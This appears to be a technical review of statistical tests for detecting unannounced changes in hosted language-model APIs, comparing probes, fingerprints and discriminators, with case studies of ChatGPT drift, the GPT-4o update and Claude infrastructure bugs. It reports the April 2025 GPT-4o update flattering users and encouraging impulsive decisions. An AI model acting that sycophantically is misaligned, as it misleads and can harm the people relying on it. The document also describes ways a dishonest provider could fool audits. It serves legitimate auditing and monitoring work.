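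At temperature 1 the choice of prompt hardly matters. At temperature 0.1 it makes a difference of several thousandfold.

Chauvin and colleagues find many exact ties between two scores, although in theory these should almost never happen. They attribute the ties to rounding and to the small fluctuations described above. To find border inputs, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any prompt that does not produce the same token every time. Three tries per prompt requires the fewest requests unless more than three quarters of the candidates are border inputs.

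Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 public endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them within 1,000 prompts. On two endpoints, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible. A prompt that is a border input for one provider's copy of a model is more likely than other prompts to be one for another provider's copy, but hardly more likely to be one for a different model.

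The full method, B3IT, stores 50 reference replies to each border input and later collects a few more. In its simplest form, it reports a change if either sample contains a token that the other lacks. This rule raises too many false alarms when there are only a few new replies. With two tied tokens, three new replies are all the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, so across five prompts the rule would raise a false alarm about three times in four. For the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues instead measure the total variation distance between the old and new replies to each prompt and average it over the prompts.

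With five prompts and three new replies to each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an expanded version of TinyChange, and hourly tests cost about $2.20 a year. It detected even a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Log probabilities still did somewhat better. The MMD test reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost as B3IT, and its best result was 0.88 at $67 a year.

An AUC of 0.9 is not enough for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a single hourly test crosses a threshold. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, such a monitor would give about 88 false alarms a year, so an auditor would have to wait for several positive results in a row.

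### Why the two baselines changed places

Accuracy on algebra questions outperformed the MMD test in the first paper, 0.878 to 0.670, but the MMD test did better in the second. Neither paper isolates the reason, though several differences between the experiments suggest one.

Temperature is the most likely explanation for the improvement in the MMD test. The first paper ran the MMD test at temperature 1, as Gao and colleagues had done, and ran the algebra questions at 0.1. The MMD test therefore had to detect small changes in answers that already varied greatly. The algebra answers had little random variation, and the 100 questions probably included some on which the model was almost evenly split between two options, which would have made them accidental border inputs. The second paper also ran both baselines at temperature zero, where the MMD test got its best scores.

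The second paper also calculates cost differently, counting a complete set of new replies every hour, while the first counts one reply per prompt. At the token counts in the first paper, $2.20 a year pays for less than half of one full-length MMD answer each hour, or about two thirds of one algebra answer, compared with 15 border-input requests. Even with answers cut to five tokens, it pays for only one MMD request an hour. The MMD test therefore had almost no data when it scored 0.61 at that price. The algebra test's long questions put it at an even greater disadvantage when tests are compared by cost.

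But cost can't fully explain the algebra test's poor results, because the test also did poorly on fine-tuned models with its original 100 questions and ten new replies to each. The kind of change may also matter. The first paper's overall scores average over fine-tuning, LoRA, noise and missing weights, while in the second paper the baselines' settings were adjusted on fine-tuned models. A model with a large share of its weights missing gets algebra questions wrong, but one step of training on a polite chat exchange may not change any answers.

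The second paper also used nine models, only four of which were in the first, and compared new replies with 50 stored ones per prompt instead of ten. It added tests of much smaller amounts of noise and pruning, which lower every method's average, and of longer fine-tuning, which raises it. The ranking of accuracy and MMD therefore depends on the set-up, and neither paper shows that one is better in general.

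### Multiple-choice fingerprints

Border inputs need a temperature close to zero. For distributional fingerprint auditing, Miao and colleagues (October 2026) instead keep the temperature at 1, because the model answers each question by picking from a short menu, and its random picks reveal its preferences.

The audit uses five such questions, two in Chinese and three in English. A program sorts each reply into one of the permitted options or into a category for invalid replies. For each question, the auditor uses Pearson's chi-squared test to compare 50 replies from the suspect service with 1,000 stored replies from a trusted one. The test sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

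This gives five p-values, $p_1$ to $p_5$, which the auditor combines with the Cauchy combination test:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

The tangent in the Cauchy method turns a p-value of 0.5 into zero and a very small one into a very large number, so one informative question can be enough to detect a change. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, compared with 0.036 under Fisher's method. The Cauchy method also handles related evidence better. It combines three p-values of 0.08 into 0.08, while Fisher's method gives 0.019.

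The tangent also causes a problem with large p-values. The published algorithm assigns a p-value of 1 to a question if both services always give the same single answer. The tangent turns that into minus infinity, which would cancel any evidence from the other four questions. The algorithm limits how small a p-value can be but not how large, so an implementation should drop such questions or add an upper limit.

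Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from 10 families, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They treated each model in turn as the one the service claimed to offer and replaced it with each of the other 15, which gave 240 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran 1,000 audits of 250 requests. The average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs, and about 0.005 for the hardest pair, in which Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3. When the service ran the model it claimed to offer, the average was between 0.5 and 0.63, close to the 0.5 expected of a well-calibrated test.

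They also report how often the audit reached the right decision for four of the claimed models. With 50 replies per question, it was right more than 99.5% of the time for all four. With ten replies per question, it was right 97.8% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. A test that always raised an alarm would score 93.75%, higher than the GLM-5.3 result, because the average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest service.

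An audit of one of these four models costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 for the stored replies, which the auditor can reuse. The stored replies can also help identify the substitute. The auditor computes how probable the suspect service's answers would be under each candidate's stored preferences and picks the candidate under which they are most probable. In simulations, this method identified the right model 98% of the time with five replies per question. However, the simulations used only substitutes from the list of candidates, which would not include a privately fine-tuned model.

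In all 240 pairs, Miao and colleagues completely replaced one model with another. They did not test a lightly retrained copy of the same model, which was the main subject of TinyChange, so the two sets of results do not show which method is more sensitive.

### Tests for an auditor who has the model

An auditor who can run a trusted copy of the model has more options. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* requires a local copy that reveals its next-token probabilities, but it needs only one reply per prompt from the service. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor generates 100 local replies, then scores them and the service's reply by how far down the local model's ranking of likely tokens their words fall. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to take any place among the local scores, so the auditor tests whether its places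 across the 100 prompts are spread evenly.

The paper measures how power rises as the service replaces a growing share of its replies, and reports the area under that curve. A test whose power never rose above its 5% false positive rate would score 0.05. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test scored 0.392 and the position-counting MMD test 0.214. The rank test also did better on hidden prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. No method worked on 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.

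A third result in that comparison is evidence against the view that the signal matters more than the test. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that used the same scores and the same number of requests as the rank test scored only 0.017 on the 4-bit Gemma. It pooled the scores from all the prompts, so differences between easy and hard prompts hid the difference between the models. The rank test had some power where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had none, because it compares replies only with others to the same prompt.

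Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) go further in *DiFR* and remove almost all the randomness. A common sampling method adds a random number to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed, which determines those random numbers, can recreate them and work out which token the service should have chosen. If the service is honest, more than 98% of its tokens match exactly. For the rest, the auditor records how far the total for the service's token fell below the highest total.

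This method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output. It needs the model's weights, the details of the sampling procedure and a shared seed. At temperature zero no seed is needed, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at that setting. Without the seed, an auditor can still check the average probability of the service's tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues show that a provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matches.

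Auditors outside the company that owns a closed model cannot use any of these local tests on it. They can use only the model's text output, or its log probabilities where the provider offers them.

### Sensitivity without meaning

The TinyChange results complicate the case for both hand-picked features and learned discriminators. The log probability of a token after "x" is a hand-picked feature, since a person chose it in advance. But it lacks the main advantage claimed for such features, because a product team can't tell from a change in it what to look into. If the log probability moves by 0.03, the team learns only that the model or the infrastructure running it is different.

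A detected change may be one that no customer would notice. One step of fine-tuning on one chat exchange, at a learning rate of one in a million, barely changes the model, and a method that detects it will also raise alarms about harmless maintenance. The multiple-choice test has a similar problem, since altered settings can trigger it when the model is the same. Conversely, a method that reads only the first token can miss changes that users would notice immediately. For example, a provider could shorten every answer by making the model more likely to stop, and the first token would stay the same.

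The experiments also include no discriminator trained on the reference and test samples. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* left out the trained text classifier of Sun and colleagues because Cai and colleagues had found that it could not identify compressed models. That is a fair reason to omit it from the compression experiments, but the paper also tests fine-tuning, hidden prompts and complete replacement of the model, and such classifiers have done very well at detecting complete replacement.

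No one trained a discriminator on the sensitive signals either. The statistic $S$ gives every token the same weight, whether its log probability is steady or erratic. A classifier trained on the same lists of 5 to 20 numbers could learn to rely on the steady ones and on combinations that move together. It would need more than ten readings per period, but at these prices a thousand readings cost less than two cents. The discriminator might outperform $S$, and comparing the two would give better evidence about the effect of learning than comparing a method that uses log probabilities with one that uses text.

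*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes running the cheap probe every hour and starting a more expensive investigation only when the probe raises an alarm. That investigation can collect fresh answers to realistic prompts and use whichever features or discriminators suit the auditor's concern. This approach fails when the probe misses a change, because the expensive tests then never run.

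## When a focused test wins and when it is blind

A test aimed at one feature has more power to detect changes in that feature but less power to detect other changes. In simple enough cases, an auditor can calculate both the gain and the loss.

### One change among 100 features

Suppose an auditor has 200 answers from March and 200 from June, and computes 100 features of each answer, such as its length, sentiment and use of particular words. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the features are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in March. The June update raises the mean of the length feature by 0.3 and leaves the other 99 features unchanged. Every test below has a false positive rate of 5%.

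The difference between two averages of 200 answers has a standard error, or typical random error, of $\sqrt{1/200 + 1/200} = 0.1$. The change in length is therefore three standard errors.

A test on length alone raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the true difference is 3 standard errors, the test's power is $\Phi(3 - 1.96) = \Phi(1.04)$, or 85%.

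**A list with a Bonferroni correction.** With ten features, each gets a significance level of 0.5%, and the threshold rises to 2.81 standard errors. Length crosses it with probability $\Phi(3 - 2.81)$, or 58%. With all 100 features, the threshold is 3.48 and the probability is $\Phi(3 - 3.48)$, or 32%. Because the unchanged features sometimes raise an alarm by chance, the probability of at least one alarm is slightly higher, at 60% with ten features and 35% with 100.

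**A sum of squares.** The auditor can instead divide each of the 100 differences by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If nothing has changed, the sum averages 100 and exceeds 124.3 only 5% of the time. The change in length raises the average by $3^2 = 9$ to 109, and the sum then has a standard deviation of 15.4. The 124.3 threshold is about one standard deviation above the new average, so the power is about 16%.

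**A trained discriminator.** A linear discriminant gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The auditor trains it on 100 answers from each month, using the difference between the two training averages as each feature's weight. These differences have a standard error of $\sqrt{2/100} = 0.141$. Length gets a weight of about 0.3, and the other 99 features get random weights of about 0.14 in size when they should get zero. On the held-out answers, the expected gap between the months' average scores is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, and its standard error is

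$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 100 \times 0.02} \times 0.141 = 0.204.$$

The gap is only 0.44 standard errors. Training determines which month should score higher, so the one-sided threshold is 1.645 and the power is $\Phi(0.44 - 1.645)$, or 11%. Averaging over random training samples raises the power to about 12%.

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) uses a formula for this discriminant's accuracy that gives 51.2% here. Someone who knew which feature had moved could reach 56%.

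The ranking changes if the update doesn't change length but shifts a feature outside the list of ten by 1.0, or ten standard errors. It changes again if the update shifts all 100 features by 0.1 each. The table gives each test's power in percent. The last column gives the number of answers per month each test would need to detect the original change in length 80% of the time.

| Test | Length moves by 0.3 | Unlisted feature moves by 1.0 | All 100 move by 0.1 | Answers needed |
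|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 85 | 5 | 17 | 175 |
| Ten features, Bonferroni | 60 | 5 | 30 | 290 |
| All 100, Bonferroni | 35 | over 99 | 48 | 410 |
| Sum of squares | 16 | over 99 | over 99 | 900 |
| Linear discriminant | 12 | 99 | 99 | 1,300 |

The first two tests never measure the unlisted feature, so more data would not help them detect a change in it. The broad tests miss the change in length because they have too little data, which an auditor can fix by collecting more.

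The table also shows that when one feature moves, testing all 100 separately with a Bonferroni correction does at least as well as the sum of squares or the discriminant. Separate tests fall behind when many features move slightly, because no single feature stands out.

### Where the discriminator loses power

Holding out half the data explains only part of the discriminator's poor result. If training had identified length perfectly, a test on the held-out half would still have had a power of 68%. Most of the loss of power comes from the 99 random weights, which add noise to every score. With only the ten listed features, the same discriminator would have a power of about 32%, so a short list helps a learned method too.

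*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) compares a test based on a classifier's accuracy with versions of Hotelling's test, a classical test for a difference in averages that amounts to the sum of squares in this example. When the change is faint and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of answers, the accuracy test has a relative efficiency of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.564, so it needs about 1.77 times as many answers to reach the same power.

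In the example, that factor has two parts. Splitting the data multiplies the required number of answers by $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, roughly the step from 900 to 1,300 in the table. Reducing each score to a right or wrong guess multiplies it by a further 1.25, to about 1,600. The much larger step, from 175 to 900, comes from looking at 100 features, and the sum of squares requires that increase even though it involves no training.

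In this setting, the best split uses half of each month's answers for training and holds out the other half. The held-out signal is proportional to $\sqrt{m(n-m)}$, where $n$ is the number of answers per month and $m$ is the number used for training, so it is largest at $m = n/2$. If the change is easy to learn, extra training answers add little, and the auditor does better by holding out more than half.

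Ramdas and colleagues conjecture that leave-one-out testing would recover what splitting loses. This method trains on all the answers but one, classifies that one, and repeats this for every answer. A permutation test would have to redo the whole procedure after each shuffle. With 400 answers and 999 shuffles, it would need 400,000 training runs, which is feasible for a linear discriminant but not for a large neural network.

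Using scores instead of right-or-wrong guesses is much more efficient, but Kim and colleagues found that accuracy becomes relatively more efficient when the data contain more extreme values. This is because a few extreme scores can distort an average, while counting correct guesses limits the influence of any one answer.

The example also makes the discriminator's task easier by making the features independent. Real features, such as length and vocabulary diversity, are correlated. Describing the variances and correlations of 100 features takes 5,050 numbers, far too many to estimate well from 200 training answers. Hotelling's test has the same problem and can lose much of its power when there are nearly as many features as answers. One remedy that Kim and colleagues analyze is to ignore the correlations, as the "naive Bayes" classifier does.

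### A limit on every test

It is natural to hope that a cleverer test could be as sensitive as the length test for all 100 features at once. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that there is a limit to this. He considers changes in many unrelated directions, such as the averages of independent features. For any test with false positive rate $\alpha$, let $\pi_i$ be its power against a change of $K$ standard errors in direction $i$. Then

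$$\sum_i (\pi_i - \alpha)^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2} - 1\right).$$

The right-hand side is a limit that does not grow with the number of directions. With $\alpha$ at 5% and changes of two standard errors, the limit is 2.55. A two-sided test aimed at one such change has 52% power, which takes up $(0.52 - 0.05)^2$, or about 0.22, of that limit. So no test can have that much power in more than 11 directions. A test that treats 100 directions equally can have at most 21% power in each.

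The proof treats the test's result as a random variable that is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. If nothing has changed, its variance is at most $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The extra power in one direction equals the covariance between this result and a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data would be if that change had happened. Likelihood ratios for unrelated directions are independent, and a single variable with limited variance can't be strongly correlated with many independent ones.

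The budget grows very quickly with the size of the change. At three standard errors, as in the example, it would allow 85% power in about 600 directions. Janssen's inequality therefore does not explain why the broad tests did so badly on the change in length, so the separate calculations are needed. The inequality matters most for faint changes, where it applies to every procedure, including one that trains a neural network first. Janssen makes this point about adaptive tests, which use the data to select directions but still have to divide limited power.

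*Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) considers tests designed to protect equally against changes in $d$ directions. The smallest change that such a test can detect with a given power grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so protecting against changes in 16 times as many directions doubles it. This matters much more to an auditor worried about subtle changes than to one worried about large changes.

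Even tests considered general detect some kinds of change better than others. Janssen notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Dima and colleagues used on each of their text features, is most sensitive to a shift in the median. He advises statisticians to find out which changes the tests in their software detect best, and to choose a test using what they know about the problem.

In an example with a single feature, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution, giving both the same mean and variance so that only their shapes differed. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst because it compares average ranks, which were equal. The Kuiper test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, did best. A small neural-network classifier had to learn how the distributions differed, but it came close behind the Kuiper test and far ahead of Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney.

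### Kernel tests and irrelevant features

Irrelevant features also weaken tests with fixed kernels, because the MMD itself can shrink as features are added. According to Reddi and colleagues, people believed otherwise partly because they confused estimation error with power. The error in estimating an MMD has a bound that does not depend on the number of features, so they assumed that the test's power did not depend on it either.

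For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\gamma$, and $d$ independent features with variance 1, a small shift of total size $\delta$ in the averages gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1 + 2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = \sqrt{d}$, which is close to what the usual median rule would choose, the squared MMD is about 0.017 when length is the only feature and 0.0003 with 99 irrelevant features added. The random error in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, so the test loses power. With such a wide bandwidth, the kernel behaves much like squared distance, so the MMD test should do about as well as the sum of squares in the table.

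Reddi and colleagues show that no choice of bandwidth can make the squared MMD fall more slowly than $1/d$ in this case. If one feature's variance changes instead of its average, the squared MMD falls as $1/d^2$ under the median rule.

They also explain why published simulations disagreed. When researchers add features to a simulation, they must decide whether the new features change too. In one experiment by Gretton and colleagues, every feature changed, and the test's power hardly fell as the number of features grew. In another, only one feature changed, and power fell quickly. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison holds the total information about the change constant, which here means changing only one feature. When someone claims that a test works on embeddings with hundreds of numbers, an auditor can likewise ask how many of those numbers changed.

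### Changes that cancel out

A focused test can fail even when it measures the right property. Suppose half of an auditor's questions are about law and half are about medicine. Accuracy on the law questions then falls from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on the medical questions rises from 60% to 90%. Total accuracy stays at 70%, so a monitor that tracks only the total reports a change about as often as it would if nothing had happened, no matter how many questions the auditor uses.

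Now give a discriminator the topic of each answer and whether it was correct. Its best rule is to assign wrong law answers and correct medical answers to June. These make up

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) = 0.70$$

of the June answers and

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 0.40$$

of the March answers. The total variation distance is therefore 0.30, and the discriminator can be right 65% of the time. With 200 answers a month, half of them held out, it would detect the change more than 99% of the time.

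The discriminator must be able to combine its inputs. A logistic regression that gives one weight to the topic and another to correctness would learn nothing, because the average of each is the same in both months. Detecting the change requires either a third input that combines the two or a more flexible model, such as a decision tree. A discriminator that reads only the text has a harder task, because it must also identify which answers are wrong.

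Hand-picked features can solve this problem too, if someone thinks to divide the questions by topic. Two accuracy tests, one for each topic, would detect the change about as reliably as the discriminator. But with 50 topics, each topic would have only four answers a month. Even if a model went from four correct answers to none on one topic, the p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029, which is above the 0.001 required by a Bonferroni correction for 50 topics. An auditor can partly avoid this by repeating the same questions and comparing the results question by question, as the accuracy test in TinyChange did.

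A discriminator would also struggle with 50 unrelated topics and four answers on each. It does better if the topics where the model got worse have something in common, such as long questions or questions about dates, because it can then learn one pattern from all of them.

Liu and colleagues built a similar artificial problem. Both samples consist of nine clusters of points in the same places, but in one sample the clusters are round and in the other each is stretched in its own way. Their learned kernel can adapt to the different shapes, and it had higher power than a Gaussian kernel, which applies the same measure of similarity everywhere.

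### The contest on images

The best-known direct comparison of these approaches is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which tested ways to detect automatically when the images sent to a classifier no longer resemble those it was trained on. It used two standard collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each with ten categories.

They altered the images in several ways, including adding noise, rotating or enlarging them, removing images of one category, and making small changes designed to fool a classifier. Most alterations came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or all of the eligible images. They tested each method's ability to detect the change at the 5% significance level, using 10 to 10,000 new images, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

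The winning method used a classifier already trained to recognize the ten categories. For each image, it outputs a probability for each category. Rabanser and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each category's probabilities and applied a Bonferroni correction. Their discriminator was a classifier two-sample test that used a neural network of the same design and held out half the data.

The table gives the percentage of changes each method detected. For comparison, the last row repeats the figures for the automated classifier test of Kübler and colleagues, who later used the same kinds of change.

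| New images | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten category probabilities, tested separately | 19 | 47 | 47 | 65 | 70 | 79 |
| Best kernel test | 20 | 40 | 43 | 53 | 61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, tested separately | 3 | 26 | 36 | 47 | 54 | 72 |
| Trained discriminator, accuracy | 1 | 11 | 21 | 42 | 51 | 67 |
| Automated classifier test (2022) | 17 | 37 | 46 | 62 | 67 | 87 |

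The experiment mostly shows the value of a representation learned in advance. The ten probabilities came from a network that had learned from at least 40,000 labeled images, so thousands of pixels were reduced to ten informative numbers before the test began. The discriminator had to learn from the images available for the test. The result isn't a win for hand-picked features, because nobody chose the probabilities one by one to describe what might change.

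The newer result suggests that much of the discriminator's disadvantage came from how it was built. Without any pretrained network, the automated test nearly matched the ten probabilities at most sample sizes, and with 10,000 images it did better, 87% to 79%.

Relying on a pretrained network made faint noise hard to detect, as in the experiments of Kübler and colleagues. The test using the ten probabilities detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Changes confined to a few images were also hard to detect. With 100 images, the test detected 64% of the changes that affected every eligible image and 25% of those that affected one in ten.

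The discriminator was more useful for explaining a change than for detecting it. Rabanser and colleagues compared MNIST's official training and test sets, which people assume to be random samples of the same collection, and detected a difference. Many of the images that the discriminator ranked as most unusual were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

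They also used the discriminator to judge whether a change did any harm. A person labels only the new images that the discriminator most confidently assigns to the new sample, then checks the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. In one case, the new images showed familiar objects from angles the classifier had not been trained on. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

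An auditor could do the same with a language model by grading the June answers that look least like the March answers. Their accuracy would show whether the change is harmful where it is strongest, but it would not estimate the model's overall accuracy.

All of these experiments use images given to a classifier, and Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work. Their ranking can't be applied directly to text, where the available representations and likely changes differ.

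### What favors each side

Knowing the direction of the change matters most. Kübler and colleagues designed their automatic test to require no expertise, but they still urge users who have a good idea of how the samples might differ to use that knowledge. For example, if a single normally distributed quantity can differ only in its average, they recommend an ordinary t-test over their own method. Kim and colleagues recommend a tailored test when data are scarce and the auditor can specify the change. They recommend a flexible classifier when the auditor cannot specify the change and the data are plentiful or highly structured. They base this advice on intuition and experiments, because a general proof seems out of reach.

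The size of the change matters because a broad search can still detect a large one. With 200 answers a month and 100 features, the length test reaches 80% power at a shift of 0.28, and the linear discriminant reaches it at about 0.76. Between those sizes, a test of the right feature will probably detect a change that the discriminant will probably miss. Above them, testing the wrong feature reduces the chance of detection far more than searching broadly does.

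A long list of separate tests works well when the change is concentrated in one feature, but a sum or a discriminator does better when it is spread thinly over many. Every method does worse when the change affects only a few answers, and if it appears only on rare prompts, the sample may not include it.

A larger sample favors the discriminator because it improves both the training and the test. A good pretrained representation reduces the number of answers needed, as the ten probabilities did for images, if it preserves the relevant difference.

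An auditor who can't decide between the two tests may be able to run both. Suppose the auditor gives the length test a significance level of 4% and assigns the remaining 1% to a sum of squares over all 100 features. The power to detect the 0.3 change in length falls only from 85% to 83%. Even at its stricter level, the sum of squares detects the change of 1.0 in the unlisted feature more than 99% of the time.

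## Unannounced changes in deployed services

An auditor who runs two tests still has to choose their combined significance level, based on whether missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm. Some missed changes in deployed services have had serious consequences. Other changes were widely noticed, but many people misread them because the chosen metric did not measure what its name suggested.

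### The ChatGPT drift study

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered the snapshots as separate dated versions, so the study measured differences between known versions rather than detecting an unannounced change. But OpenAI maintained each snapshot for only a few months, so developers eventually had to accept the new behavior.

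In the first version of the study, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 98% in March to 2% in June. Confino (2023) reported this in Fortune as a decline in ChatGPT's math. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". GPT-4 had probably never been able to identify primes, and its accuracy fell because its default guess had changed.

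Chen and colleagues' revised version uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. This result depends on which composites they used. Narayanan and Kapoor chose composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score 83.7%, almost exactly the March result, and one that always answered "composite" would score 50%. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but Chen and colleagues report that the March model recognized multiples of 2 and 5, and give an example in which it failed to see that 4,323 is divisible by 3.

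The June model skipped the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Word count or almost any general test would presumably have detected this change after a handful of answers. To interpret it, an auditor would also have needed to record how often the model answered "prime".

The coding result has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% in March and 10% in June. The June model had wrapped its code in formatting marks for a chat window, which made the code invalid. With the extra text removed, the June model passed 70% and the March model still passed 52%. With only 50 problems, that gain is not quite significant at the 5% level under a standard approximation, but it is no evidence of a decline. *Test Before You Deploy* cites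 the fall to 10% as drift "without any version change", but it omits the 70% result, and the two snapshots were different versions.

The 10% figure was the right one for a company whose software ran the answers directly, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They distinguish a model's capability, which comes mostly from expensive initial training, from its behavior, which cheap and frequent fine-tuning can alter. A change in behavior can break a product even if the capability is intact. An auditor can separate the two by recording whether the code runs as delivered and whether it runs after cleaning.

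A change in format can also produce an apparent improvement. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, the model found the right answer but gave it in a format that the program running the searches could not read, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

A stable score can also hide changes. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, its response rate rose by 2 points and 27% of its opinions changed, compared with a few percent when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice. Some of the exam changes will also be random variation. Still, a monitor that tracked only accuracy or refusals would probably have missed most of the changes on these two tasks, while a question-by-question comparison would have caught them.

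### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Results from automated tests, including tests of behavior, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and began withdrawing it on April 28.

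The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests count the same kind of rating, so a model trained partly to get good ratings would be expected to get them in the test, whether or not its answers were good for users.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of methods that might have caught the problem, so this paragraph is inference. The obvious choice is a hand-picked score for sycophancy. For example, a tester could show the model a poor business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. A general test would only have shown that the model had changed, which OpenAI already knew. A discriminator trained on old and new answers might have helped if someone had read the answers it scored as most typical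 of the new version, because they would probably have included flattery. Both methods would have needed prompts in which people ask for advice or approval. OpenAI admits that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgment, even when A/B results look good. This will presumably delay some harmless updates, so the company has accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

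### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic described a different kind of miss in September 2025 in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Nobody had retrained the models. According to InfoQ (2025), three infrastructure bugs overlapped:

- A routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A misconfigured server corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28 and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
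- A compiler bug disrupted the step that shortlists the most probable next tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that grades only the final result misses errors that the model corrects along the way. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

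The routing error was hard to detect from outside because it affected a small share of requests. According to an unofficial copy of the postmortem, that share was about 0.8% when the error began on August 5. At the 16% peak, a discriminator that recognized every affected answer would be right 58% of the time and would need about 240 held-out answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 0.8%, it would be right 50.4% of the time and would need nearly 100,000 answers for the same chance. These are best-case figures, since many affected answers must have looked normal.

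Anthropic, unlike outsiders, could have compared answers between groups of servers to look for the fault. If the affected requests all went to one group, this comparison would have shown the difference undiluted by normal answers, even when that group handled less than 1% of the traffic. This is inference, and it assumes that the fault changed the text enough to detect.

A simple feature would probably have been best for detecting the corrupted output. *Test Before You Deploy* describes the symptom as stray characters outside the basic English set. If a healthy model never produces them in reply to certain plain English prompts, a single occurrence justifies an alarm. Even if the fault affected only one answer in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 answers would contain at least one case 95% of the time. A test based on a discriminator's accuracy would need about six million held-out answers to detect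 the same fault 80% of the time. A test based on its average logit could do much better, but only if the discriminator's training data had included enough corrupted answers.

The compiler bug altered token selection, so probes that record a single token might have detected it, but only if their requests reached the affected servers.

### Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic received a second series of complaints, this time about its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who monitored only the API would not have detected the changes.

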